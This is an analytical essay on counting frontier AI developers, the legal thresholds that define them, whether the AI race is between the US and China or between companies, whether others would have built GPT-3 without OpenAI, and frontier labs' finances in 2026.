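The same researchers also counted the notable models each year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, a threshold that moves with the frontier. The historical median is three. The number has grown by about 11 percent a year since 2010, but the trend is weak, and their scenarios for 2030 range from 3 models to 56. The number of frontier models therefore grows explosively when measured against the fixed 10^26 threshold, but slowly, if at all, when measured relative to the largest run.

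### Who counts under the law

Legislators have mostly used fixed thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. The Act would cover those of the 12 organisations above that offer such models in Europe, so the number of developers covered in mid-2025 was roughly 12 at most. Alibaba has probably joined them since with Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI estimates took 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train.

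California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, and Illinois's SB 315 also regulates large frontier developers. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

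Probably five companies meet both of California's conditions: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the five leading laboratories whose use of computing power Epoch AI tracks. According to published estimates, only Anthropic and xAI had passed 10^26 operations by mid-2025, but training runs have grown since, and the law also counts fine-tuning, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have far more revenue than the law requires, so any of them could join the group with a single large training run.

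Estimates up to spring 2026 suggest that California's threshold excludes the best-known Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek was within a year of the frontier, but its V4 Pro took less than a tenth of the compute needed to meet the threshold. The EU's threshold covers more companies, but it includes obsolete models from 2023 and, if the estimate is right, narrowly misses V4 Pro.

More developers will meet the legal definitions as compute gets cheaper, unless governments raise the thresholds. The revenue condition should slow this growth in the American states. California's legislators anticipated the growth and told a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

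### Countries, and companies that are hard to place

Nearly all the developers are American or Chinese, whichever count is used. Of the nine companies in the July table, five are American and four are Chinese. The compute list adds one company each from France and Saudi Arabia. The United States and China also produce the overwhelming majority of leading models on the OECD's economic frontier.

Britain could also count as a country with a frontier developer, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though it belongs to an American company. Epoch AI's tables from May and July list DeepMind under the United States, while Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* names the United Kingdom. If Gemini is British, then Britain had the world's leading model in March 2025 and again that November, and the United States has not produced every leading model since 2023. I would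 count DeepMind as American for most purposes, because its parent company pays for the chips and can decide what to release. But the British government has real power over a laboratory with so many staff in London, so a list of governments that matter for safety should include Britain.

Mistral is Europe's only candidate for a frontier developer. It trained Mistral Large 2 in 2024 with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold at which EU law classes a model as posing systemic risk. But by February 2026 Mistral was almost 18 months behind the frontier.

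Meta is hard to count because it can leave the group of frontier developers and return. A count in February 2026 would have left Meta out, because the company was then even further behind than Mistral, but it released Muse Spark two months later.

Chinese laboratories are easy to overlook when counting only sellers of closed models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counted four substantive providers of closed models and found the open-weight market far more crowded. Whether a developer's models are closed or open-weight is a better guide to its business model than to its level of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, the top four models on Artificial Analysis' index were closed and the next four were open-weight.

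### Choosing a count

For an agreement to pause development, the cut-off should depend on the length of the pause. If the leaders stop for six months, a rival that is five months behind and keeps working can catch up before they start again. On the July figures, a three-month pause needs two signatories and a six-month pause needs three, all American. A one-year pause needs at least nine, four of them Chinese. These are minimums, because a company slightly further behind may be improving faster than the leaders did, and one like Meta may have the resources to return to the frontier. It is therefore sensible to invite any developer with enough compute for a frontier training run, regardless of how good its current model is.

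The OECD's count is more useful for questions about market power, because it reflects what buyers can choose between. Market shares would be better still, but the OECD's economists say they are hard to obtain. Revenue figures suggest that the market is much less evenly divided than a count of eight frontier developers implies. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The number of suppliers also depends on what a customer needs, ranging from perhaps one or two for the most capable model to dozens for simple tasks.

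None of these counts is a good measure of national standing. The United States leads China by two developers to none with a three-month cut-off and by five to four with a twelve-month one, but neither ratio shows how far apart the countries are. Stanford HAI's tally of notable models in 2025, 59 American and 35 Chinese, also favors companies that release many models. (A digest of the same report published in April gave 50 and 30.) The lag of a country's best model behind the frontier is more informative. The number of developers does show how much a country depends on any one of them. China has four companies within a year of the frontier, so it could lose DeepSeek with little change in its position, whereas Europe has no company to replace Mistral.

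## Is the contest between countries or between companies?

American frontier developers react to one another more than to Chinese companies, so a list of developers by country doesn't show whom each company is trying to beat. The American and Chinese governments also seem to have different goals, since China's has put far more effort into using AI than into reaching AGI first. The main contest therefore isn't between the two countries, although their governments do compete in chips, weapons and export policy.

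### American companies and their rivals

OpenAI was founded as a rival to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if nobody could stop AI, he would rather somebody other than Google got there first, and they launched OpenAI that December. Musk put in $38 million in the early years, later sued Altman for turning it toward profit, and lost the case in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. In an email to the video-game executive Gabe Newell, which was among the trial exhibits, Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI competing with "Google/Deepmind" (Lawler, 2026).

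Neither man was writing for the public, so these emails are better evidence than speeches or testimony. Altman's reported warning about China in 2017 is weaker evidence because he was asking officials for money, though his view may also have changed by then.

Release dates also suggest that companies are racing each other. Anthropic released its first Claude model on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and OpenAI presented GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference. These dates could be coincidences, so managers' reactions to a rival's success are better evidence. Google's managers declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out. Altman declared one at OpenAI in December 2025, about two weeks after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, and the company released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

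American companies also react to Chinese releases. A week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward, and that August OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. But no Chinese company has taken first place on Epoch AI's index, so American companies have only lost the lead to each other.

The spending is also hard to explain by competition with China alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion over three years. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, gave these figures to a House committee in April 2026 while testifying about Chinese copying of American AI (Chan 2026). They average about $160 billion a year for each American company and less than $18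 billion a year for Alibaba. A company that only wanted to stay ahead of Alibaba could spend much less.

In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), Chan attributed the spending to a race among American laboratories to reach AGI first. That is probably only part of the explanation, because Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to other businesses and would be building data centres even if nobody believed in AGI.

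The competition for staff is mostly local too. In 2025 Altman complained that Meta was offering his researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. By comparison, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $10 million. The historian Ferguson reckons in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that this is less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory earns.

Hostility between American companies is only part of the case that the race to AGI is mainly among them. To race for AGI, a company has to want it, have the means to attempt it, and fear that someone else will get there first. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI plausibly meet all three conditions. Alibaba meets at least the first, since *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists it with Meta among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence.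 But it has much less money and compute for the attempt than the American companies do.

Still, American companies sometimes cooperate against foreign competitors. Chan told the committee that the leading ones were sharing information to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. They also do business with each other. For example, Anthropic made a deal to use data centres belonging to SpaceX, which owns its rival xAI.

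### Ferguson's two races

Ferguson, writing in June 2026, thinks both descriptions are right. He sees two "barely controlled" races, one between the United States and China and one between "around five (perhaps just two—at most a dozen)" companies. He compares the companies to the five Mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new and enormous market while the authorities look on.

Ferguson's main evidence is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos Preview and $100 million in credits to find and repair flaws in their software. Ferguson thinks the real purpose was to threaten Anthropic's rivals by showing the biggest users of AI how powerful its weapon was. OpenAI, which was not included, soon offered GPT-5.5 to "critical cyber defenders" first. That looks like another case of one American company responding to another. But Google,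 one of Anthropic's closest competitors, was included, which is odd if Anthropic meant the project as a threat to all its rivals. Ferguson also calls the competition "completely unregulated", although California's law on frontier developers had been in force since January.

He considers the race between the superpowers more dangerous. He compares America's possession of Mythos to its monopoly on the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949. Chinese leaders might fear an attack on their computer systems and act first. Their most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the factories that make America's best chips. They might not need to invade, since they could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports.

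This danger depends partly on how long an American monopoly lasts. Kimi K3.1 Pro has already roughly matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests, so the monopoly in that field lasted months, compared with four years for the nuclear monopoly. A government that can catch up within months has less reason to risk a war, provided its leaders know they are catching up.

Ferguson and Chan disagree about whether the race between countries drives the race between companies or the reverse. Ferguson expects that calming competition between the superpowers "would reduce the need for mafia-like behavior" by American companies. Chan thinks the companies' race for AGI shapes how Americans see China. The chronology supports Chan's view, because Altman and Musk were trying to beat Google two years before China published its plan to lead in AI. A truce between governments would remove one of the companies' arguments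 against regulation, but each company would still have a competitor a few weeks behind it.

### What the Chinese government is trying to do

China's most detailed national AI strategy is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and provinces to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. The plan sets targets for "smart terminal devices" and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It covers uses as specific as farm robots, elder care and companionship, but has no target for AGI or superintelligence.

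That omission proves little by itself, because a plan for adopting a technology needn't cover research goals. The broader 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, is stronger evidence. It calls only for China to "explore" paths to general AI, and the government's work report for 2026 omits the subject. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan infers that officials see AGI as worth studying over several years but not urgent enough to include in the 2026 report.

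Several analysts add that the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can simply mean "general-purpose AI". When the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for its development in 2023, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained that the term meant AI that isn't confined to one task. The Skeptic cites this article in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI. But the passage that Chan (2026) translates in *Does China care about AGI?* also equates general AI with "strong AI" that reasons in a human-like way, which is fairly close to what Americans mean by AGI. The argument from translation is therefore weaker than it looks.

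The government's actions on computing power are more informative. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working closely together. China is building a national computing network, but its purpose is to send work to underused data centres around the country. Chan saw no sign of the state taking over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent. The industry ministry did fund "AGI" projects, but it grouped AGI with the metaverse, and the data centres described in the projects had only 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

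Whether the government has centralised compute is a flawed test of whether a country is racing, because neither the American nor the Chinese government has done so. But American companies built giant clusters with private money, and as of early 2025 nobody in China had built one of that size. ChinaTalk's Believer blames American export controls for this. The Skeptic replies that China added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them among many small sites. The Skeptic's argument is stronger, though chips of mixed makes and quality would be harder to combine than the total suggests.

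Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Transformer, thinks the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders believe AI matters but aren't organising policy around AGI. In his view they care more about efficiency, adoption and robots. They also care about control. Baidu had a chatbot ready to demonstrate in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license it. The government would be unlikely to have delayed a leading company this way if it believed that whoever reached AGI first would rule the world.

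In The Cairo Review, the analyst Paul Triolo argued that China's leading developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces. Even if this is true, it may not be very reassuring. Chan says China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. These agencies can download an open-weight model without any connection to its developer.

By March 2026 Triolo was describing the government's new five-year plan as more driven by security than the last one, which predated the American chip controls. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the last. The new plan also talks of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", which he thought strikingly similar to the language of the American plan.

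Chinese diplomats speak very differently to foreigners. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning said in June 2026, when asked about the AI race, that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) described her answer as a response to "Western media hype". In August, another spokesman opposed "camp-based confrontation" after reports that Washington would make countries choose between its AI partnership and rival ones, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

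China was itself founding such a rival, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) counted 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. The foreign ministry's statements are therefore poor evidence that China isn't competing, although they fit the view that it is competing more for users and influence than for AGI.

### What Chinese companies are trying to do

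The heads of China's AI companies talk about AGI much as Americans do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), said the company's original purpose was to find out what AGI is. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, can't have meant merely "general-purpose AI" when he predicted in 2025 that AI would move past AGI to a superintelligence "capable of iterative self-improvement".

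Chinese developers have much less money to pursue AGI than their American rivals. Transformer puts Zhipu's total fundraising, including its stock-market listing, at around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Many also doubt that coming first is worth the cost. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued at a conference in Beijing that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. A developer who believes this can want AGI very much without trying to build it first.

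Chinese companies, like American ones, compete hardest against domestic rivals. DeepSeek set off a price war in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices within weeks. On the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday in 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Alibaba released a new model and advertised it as better than DeepSeek's V3. Alibaba also owns stakes in Moonshot and Zhipu, whose models compete with its own. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun of Yale describes companies adapting to state priorities because it is profitable. For example, government buyers may give Chinese products a 20 percent price advantage, and Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips partly to qualify for public contracts. The state therefore influences what companies build without choosing their models.

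The contrast between an American focus on AGI and a Chinese focus on applications may also be too simple. Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California for a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, believes that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If he is right, putting AI into factories and robots is a way of pursuing AGI. CSET makes a similar argument about Wuhan, where the local authorities have backed AGI initiatives and large computing centres. The city's planned capacity for 2025 was 30 exaflops (3 × 10^19 operations a second), spread over several centres. That equals about 30,000 leading chips at 10^15 operations a second each, which is substantial for one city but much less than a single leading American cluster.

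### Hidden or changing aims

Chan argues against the possibility that China's leaders are pursuing AGI in secret. If they were, he says, they would have told company heads to stop talking about it. They would also be importing every Nvidia chip they could get, centralising compute, and keeping the best models closed. When he wrote in February 2026, they were doing none of these three things.

The third sign has since become less clear. In July, *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reported that regulators were discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. But Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society's visitors that summer that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, and in November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even if officials do restrict access, their reason could be to keep hackers or competitors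 from using the models, which has nothing to do with AGI.

State support for chips is ambiguous for a similar reason. Chan doubts that Beijing is racing to AGI but calls its semiconductor effort "Manhattan Project-like", and the new five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of the country's AI-chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 percent before 2023. A country would need these chips whether it planned a sprint to AGI or wanted AI in every factory and hospital, and the programme would make it easier to switch from one goal to the other.

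Some people may already be changing course. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap in AI that improves itself. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same post describes an article that month in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, which warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication.

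The *Qiushi* article shows that at least some people near the top of the party take superintelligence seriously. That gives them reason both to want it first and to fear it, and the article did not call for slowing down. ChinaTalk judged in early 2025 that the Skeptic had the stronger case on government policy, but warned that the evidence could change. At the end of 2026, that judgment still looks right for the government but much less secure for the companies.

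### Chips, researchers, money and methods

Neither country makes frontier models alone. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply in quantity. These machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows finer patterns. The United States persuaded the Dutch government to keep the machines from China. Chinese factories therefore print their finest circuits in several passes on older machines, which wastes more chips and raises the cost of each. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

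The American controls depend on other governments. The Cairo Review describes the Dutch and Japanese governments as unwilling participants, and both have resisted parts of the controls.

People and ideas cross the border more easily. According to Chan's testimony, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Many of them were working in the United States, and such researchers can take their experience to China, as Yao and Zhu did. Ideas also spread through published papers. Chinese developers use the transformer, which came from Google. DeepSeek published a technique that saves computation by having the model compare each word with only some of the others. Z.ai adopted it, and American companies can read the same papers.

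Some American companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast that some American companies were uneasy about Chinese models but would use them because they cost 5 percent as much as American ones. This use helps China spread its technology around the world. American investors, meanwhile, are funding the competition to build the best model.

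Money crosses borders less freely, because the US government restricts American investment in Chinese AI. The funding gap between American and Chinese companies suggests that these restrictions matter a lot to companies that can't raise enough at home. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong, where foreigners can buy them, but raised little by American standards.

### Where the governments compete

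The contest is most clearly between countries in chips, because governments decide who may buy them. Washington blocked Huawei from using TSMC and kept ASML's best machines out of China during Trump's first term, then restricted AI chip exports to China in 2022. Each step led Beijing to spend more on replacements, as in an arms race. Chan thinks the controls slow Chinese developers now but may speed up China's chip industry in the long run. Companies take part, but Nvidia needs the US government's permission to sell its best chips to China.

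It also fits military AI, where the customers are governments preparing for a possible war with each other. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" American force. Palantir's Maven system, which helps officers find and strike targets, had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. American forces used it with Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran. Ferguson suspects that press reports exaggerated AI's importance in that war, but he thinks the reports still frightened America's adversaries.

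The idea of a race between countries fits government policy much better than it fits competition among frontier developers. If every Chinese developer closed tomorrow, the export controls would lose their main target and the Pentagon would lose its main reason to hurry. But Anthropic would still have OpenAI and Google close behind it, and all three would have nearly as much reason as they do now to release their next models quickly.

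## If the first developers had held back, would others have built the same models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now so closely matched that each can plausibly argue that stopping alone would change little. This argument, "if we don't build it, someone else will", was weaker between 2019 and 2022, when very large language models made almost no money and few organisations wanted one. If OpenAI had never built GPT-3, someone else would almost certainly have built something like it, though it might have taken another year. DeepMind or Google would most likely have built it, rather than a Chinese laboratory.

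### Few believers in scale

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and many researchers thought it was a waste of money. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, the pseudonymous writer Gwern summed up the first reaction with the phrase "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper".

Gwern had disagreed from the start. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) explained the hypothesis that simple neural networks become more intelligent if developers just make them larger and train them on more data with more compute. OpenAI's leading researchers believed this, but hardly anyone else with enough money did. Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, was too focused on practical uses. DeepMind expected to build AGI by finding the right algorithm for each part of the brain. OpenAI couldn't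 hope to beat DeepMind at that, so it had little to lose by scaling up instead.

Google and DeepMind had the means to build GPT-3, which took only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind had built in 2017 to play the board game Go. If they lacked only conviction, as Gwern thought, one developer's decision to go ahead could make a large difference.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues more generally against treating technologies as inevitable. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. Others were delayed because nobody took an interest. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria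 in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Penicillin is the closer parallel to GPT-3, because no regulator was stopping Google from training a huge language model in 2019. But Grace chose these examples to show that long delays are possible, so they are not much help in estimating how long GPT-3 would have been delayed.

In a 2023 article for Time, Katja Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway. His excuse depends on whether Bob would have sprinted if the first person had held back, which nobody can find out once the first person has started running.

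### The models that followed

The table counts the months from GPT-3's paper to each model's first public announcement or paper.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Public | Months after GPT-3 | Independent or a response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | 207 billion | Apr 2021 | 11 | Response |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 82 billion | May 2021 | 12 | Response |
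| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI, China | 1.75 trillion | Jun 2021 | 12 | Probably a response |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | Aug 2021 | 14 | Probably a response |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, United States | 530 billion | Oct 2021 | 16 | Partly independent |
| Gopher | DeepMind, Britain | 280 billion | Dec 2021 | 18 (trained within 7) | Partly independent |
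| PaLM | Google, United States | 540 billion | Apr 2022 | 22 | Mostly a response |

Huawei and Naver were following OpenAI. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) wrote in *PanGu-α* that GPT-3 had inspired their design. They wanted a Chinese counterpart because OpenAI gave only limited access to a model trained mainly on English. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, called Naver's HyperCLOVA "a Korean variant" of GPT-3 and copied its architecture. Less than 0.02 percent of GPT-3's training text was Korean, so Naver had an obvious opportunity. Training the version the researchers tested took only 13.4 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips.

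The motives behind Jurassic-1 and Wu Dao 2.0 are harder to document. AI21 Labs chose a size within 2 percent of GPT-3's, probably not by coincidence. The Beijing academy used a "mixture of experts", in which only a fraction of the parameters work on each word, so Wu Dao 2.0 didn't necessarily need ten times GPT-3's computation even though it had ten times as many parameters, at 1.75 trillion. PanGu-α's parameter count also makes it look more impressive than it was. Zeng and colleagues reported that their models were still under-trained, and they tested only the two smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, on tasks like those that had made GPT-3 famous.

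Microsoft and Nvidia have a much better claim to have worked independently. Nvidia trained Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, in 2019. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, in February 2020, three months before OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes the successor to both, which was about thirty times the size of Turing-NLG, but the companies made that jump only after GPT-3 had shown that larger models performed better.

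Google had also trained large language models before GPT-3, including one with 11 billion parameters in 2019. But Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study, concludes that neither Google nor DeepMind had realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. They already had the engineers, data and computing power, and they built similar models once they knew GPT-3 had succeeded.

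DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but didn't publish it for another year. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) disclosed in *Scaling Language Models* that DeepMind had trained Gopher in November and December 2020, over 920 hours on 4,096 of Google's chips. Gopher was 60 percent larger than GPT-3 and was trained on the same quantity of text.

On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern pointed out that nobody had produced a model anywhere near GPT-3's size, and judged that DeepMind lacked the vision to try. DeepMind started training Gopher the next month, which undermines one of Gwern's best pieces of evidence. But Gwern could still have been right about what DeepMind would have done without GPT-3.

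### Copying and independent discovery

The number of imitators shows how easy GPT-3 was to copy, but not whether anyone would have built such a model without seeing it done first. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer "is already some 50% of his way toward that answer". Before GPT-3 was published in May 2020, a manager asked to approve a $10 million training run had to consider that it might produce nothing of value, but afterwards the manager could read the results of a run that had worked.

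If OpenAI had held back, other developers would also have lacked the publicity and technical details that helped them. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the most important factor that sped up similar projects. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, saved about a month by copying the training settings that OpenAI had published.

A project that was under way before its developers knew about GPT-3 is different, because their reason for starting didn't depend on GPT-3. Turing-NLG was one such project. The discovery that prediction errors fall smoothly as models grow, which was the main scientific reason to expect GPT-3 to work, didn't depend on GPT-3 either. Nor did it depend on any one group. Rae and colleagues credit two groups with finding it independently, in different kinds of neural network, and researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published an early paper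 on scaling in 2017.

Gopher's dates alone can't show whether DeepMind would have built it without GPT-3. Training began five months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, so DeepMind could have reacted to it. When Meta later set out to replicate GPT-3, it produced OPT-175B in about 78 days, though with better chips and more free software than DeepMind had in 2020.

More useful evidence comes from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He recalled that the people behind Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So DeepMind was moving toward larger models anyway, but his account doesn't show whether it would have gone as far as Gopher's 280 billion parameters without that push.

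### Whether, when and from whom

Somebody else would almost certainly have built a model like GPT-3 eventually, if only out of curiosity once the price had fallen far enough. Google had published the transformer, several companies were already training larger models every few months, and the cost was falling. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on the final training run for GPT-3, and that Meta spent about $1.7 million on the one for OPT-175B two years later. Some of that saving came from methods that people published in response to GPT-3, but much of it came from better chips, which Nvidia would have sold anyway.

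The length of the delay is much less certain. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling, another group would have made the same discoveries about six months later, with a 90 percent interval of one to eighteen months.

The growth of earlier models gives a rough check on how long others would have taken to reach GPT-3's size. The largest published model of this type grew from 1.5 billion parameters (GPT-2, February 2019) to 17 billion (Turing-NLG, February 2020), about elevenfold in a year. Another year at that rate would have produced a model slightly larger than GPT-3 in February 2021, nine months after OpenAI's paper. But growth had been slowing, and size only doubled in the six months between Megatron in August 2019 and Turing-NLG. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size would have arrived around October 2021, a delay of 17 months. If Gwern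 was right about the lack of conviction, companies might have stopped paying for larger models before either date.

These estimates also assume that OpenAI held back only in 2020. Nvidia based Megatron on GPT-2's design, so if OpenAI had stopped before GPT-2, some of the apparently independent work would have started later or taken a different form.

The delay would also have been longer if several developers had held back together. Because Google owned DeepMind, a decision by Google and OpenAI would have covered the three leading developers of language models. Microsoft and Nvidia came next, and they took 16 months to announce their model even with GPT-3 as encouragement. There were few other candidates. Rethink Priorities is 85 percent confident that no university, state laboratory, independent group or very small company built a comparable model by itself within two years of GPT-3. An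 agreement among four or five companies might therefore have delayed these models by well over a year, although more developers could have afforded to build one each month as prices fell.

If OpenAI had held back in 2020, Chinese developers probably would not have built the same models then. This weakens the argument that "someone else will build it", since people who say this usually mean someone less responsible, and in America that often means China. Huawei had the ability, since it trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of its own processors, but its researchers were following OpenAI's example. There may have been earlier Chinese plans that never appeared in a published paper.

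DeepMind, the most likely alternative developer, was if anything more cautious than OpenAI about publishing. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by about nine months and OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by about four, both partly to keep a powerful model from spreading. One OpenAI employee remembered the wait as "white-knuckling", for fear that another group would publish first. This suggests that people at OpenAI believed at the time that others would build the same models if they held back, and were willing to take a small risk of being wrong.

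### After ChatGPT

By late 2022 the argument that others would have built the same models had become much stronger. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, finished training an early version of its chatbot Claude that summer and decided not to release it. OpenAI released a similar product, ChatGPT, that November.

ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to Time's *THE AI ARMS RACE IS CHANGING EVERYTHING* (2023), and hundreds of other products that generated text, pictures or code were competing for attention. That month, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI. By March, *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'* (Mollman, 2023) was describing Microsoft and Google as racing to offer new AI tools. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI were all founded in 2023. By mid-2025, twelve organisations had trained models using more than 10^25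 operations. With that many developers, one company's withdrawal would have done little to delay the next model.

None of this shows that the models of 2020 were inevitable, because most of these companies and investors were responding to a product that grew out of GPT-3. If the first developers had held back, the rush could have been delayed even longer than the technology. DeepMind kept Gopher private, and Google didn't let the public use PaLM. If only they had had such models, a chatbot that anyone could try, and the money that followed it, might have come years after the first model good enough to support it.

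### Documents that could settle it

The most useful evidence would be internal records from before 28 May 2020, when the GPT-3 paper was published. If DeepMind, Google or Microsoft had already proposed a language model of 100 billion parameters or more, or reserved the chips to train one, then another developer was already on course to build a model like GPT-3, and the planned dates would show roughly when. A proposal that managers had rejected in 2019 and approved in June 2020 would suggest that GPT-3 changed their minds, especially if the proposal cited it. Grant applications and chip orders from the Beijing academy and Huawei could provide similar evidence for China.

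Some of these records may still become public. Musk's lawsuit against Altman revealed private emails from OpenAI's early years, and a case involving Google or Microsoft could reveal what their plans were in 2019 and 2020.

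## Why did the field concentrate before it was profitable?

As of late 2026, no company whose main business is building frontier models was profitable under standard accounting rules. Anthropic came close, OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue, and the two Chinese developers that publish accounts lost between two and three dollars for every dollar of revenue. Yet only a few companies had ever been near the frontier. Both facts follow largely from developers having to pay for a model before it earns any revenue. The number of developers depends on how many can persuade someone to cover that cost, and investors decide based on what they expect the market to earn eventually.

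### Who was making money in late 2026

| Developer | Period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jul–Sep 2026 | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | $1.5 trillion (Nov) |
| OpenAI | Jul–Sep 2026 | $10 billion | Operating loss of $13.5 billion | $1.25 trillion (Nov, reported) |
| SpaceX's AI division, including xAI | Jul–Sep 2026 | $7.6 billion | Unclear | $1.77 trillion (Jun, all of SpaceX) |
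| Z.ai | Jan–Jun 2026 | About $140 million | Net loss of about $300 million | $80 billion (Jun) |
| MiniMax | Jan–Jun 2026 | $117 million | Net loss of $358 million | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Moonshot | No public accounts | – | – | $50 billion (Oct) |
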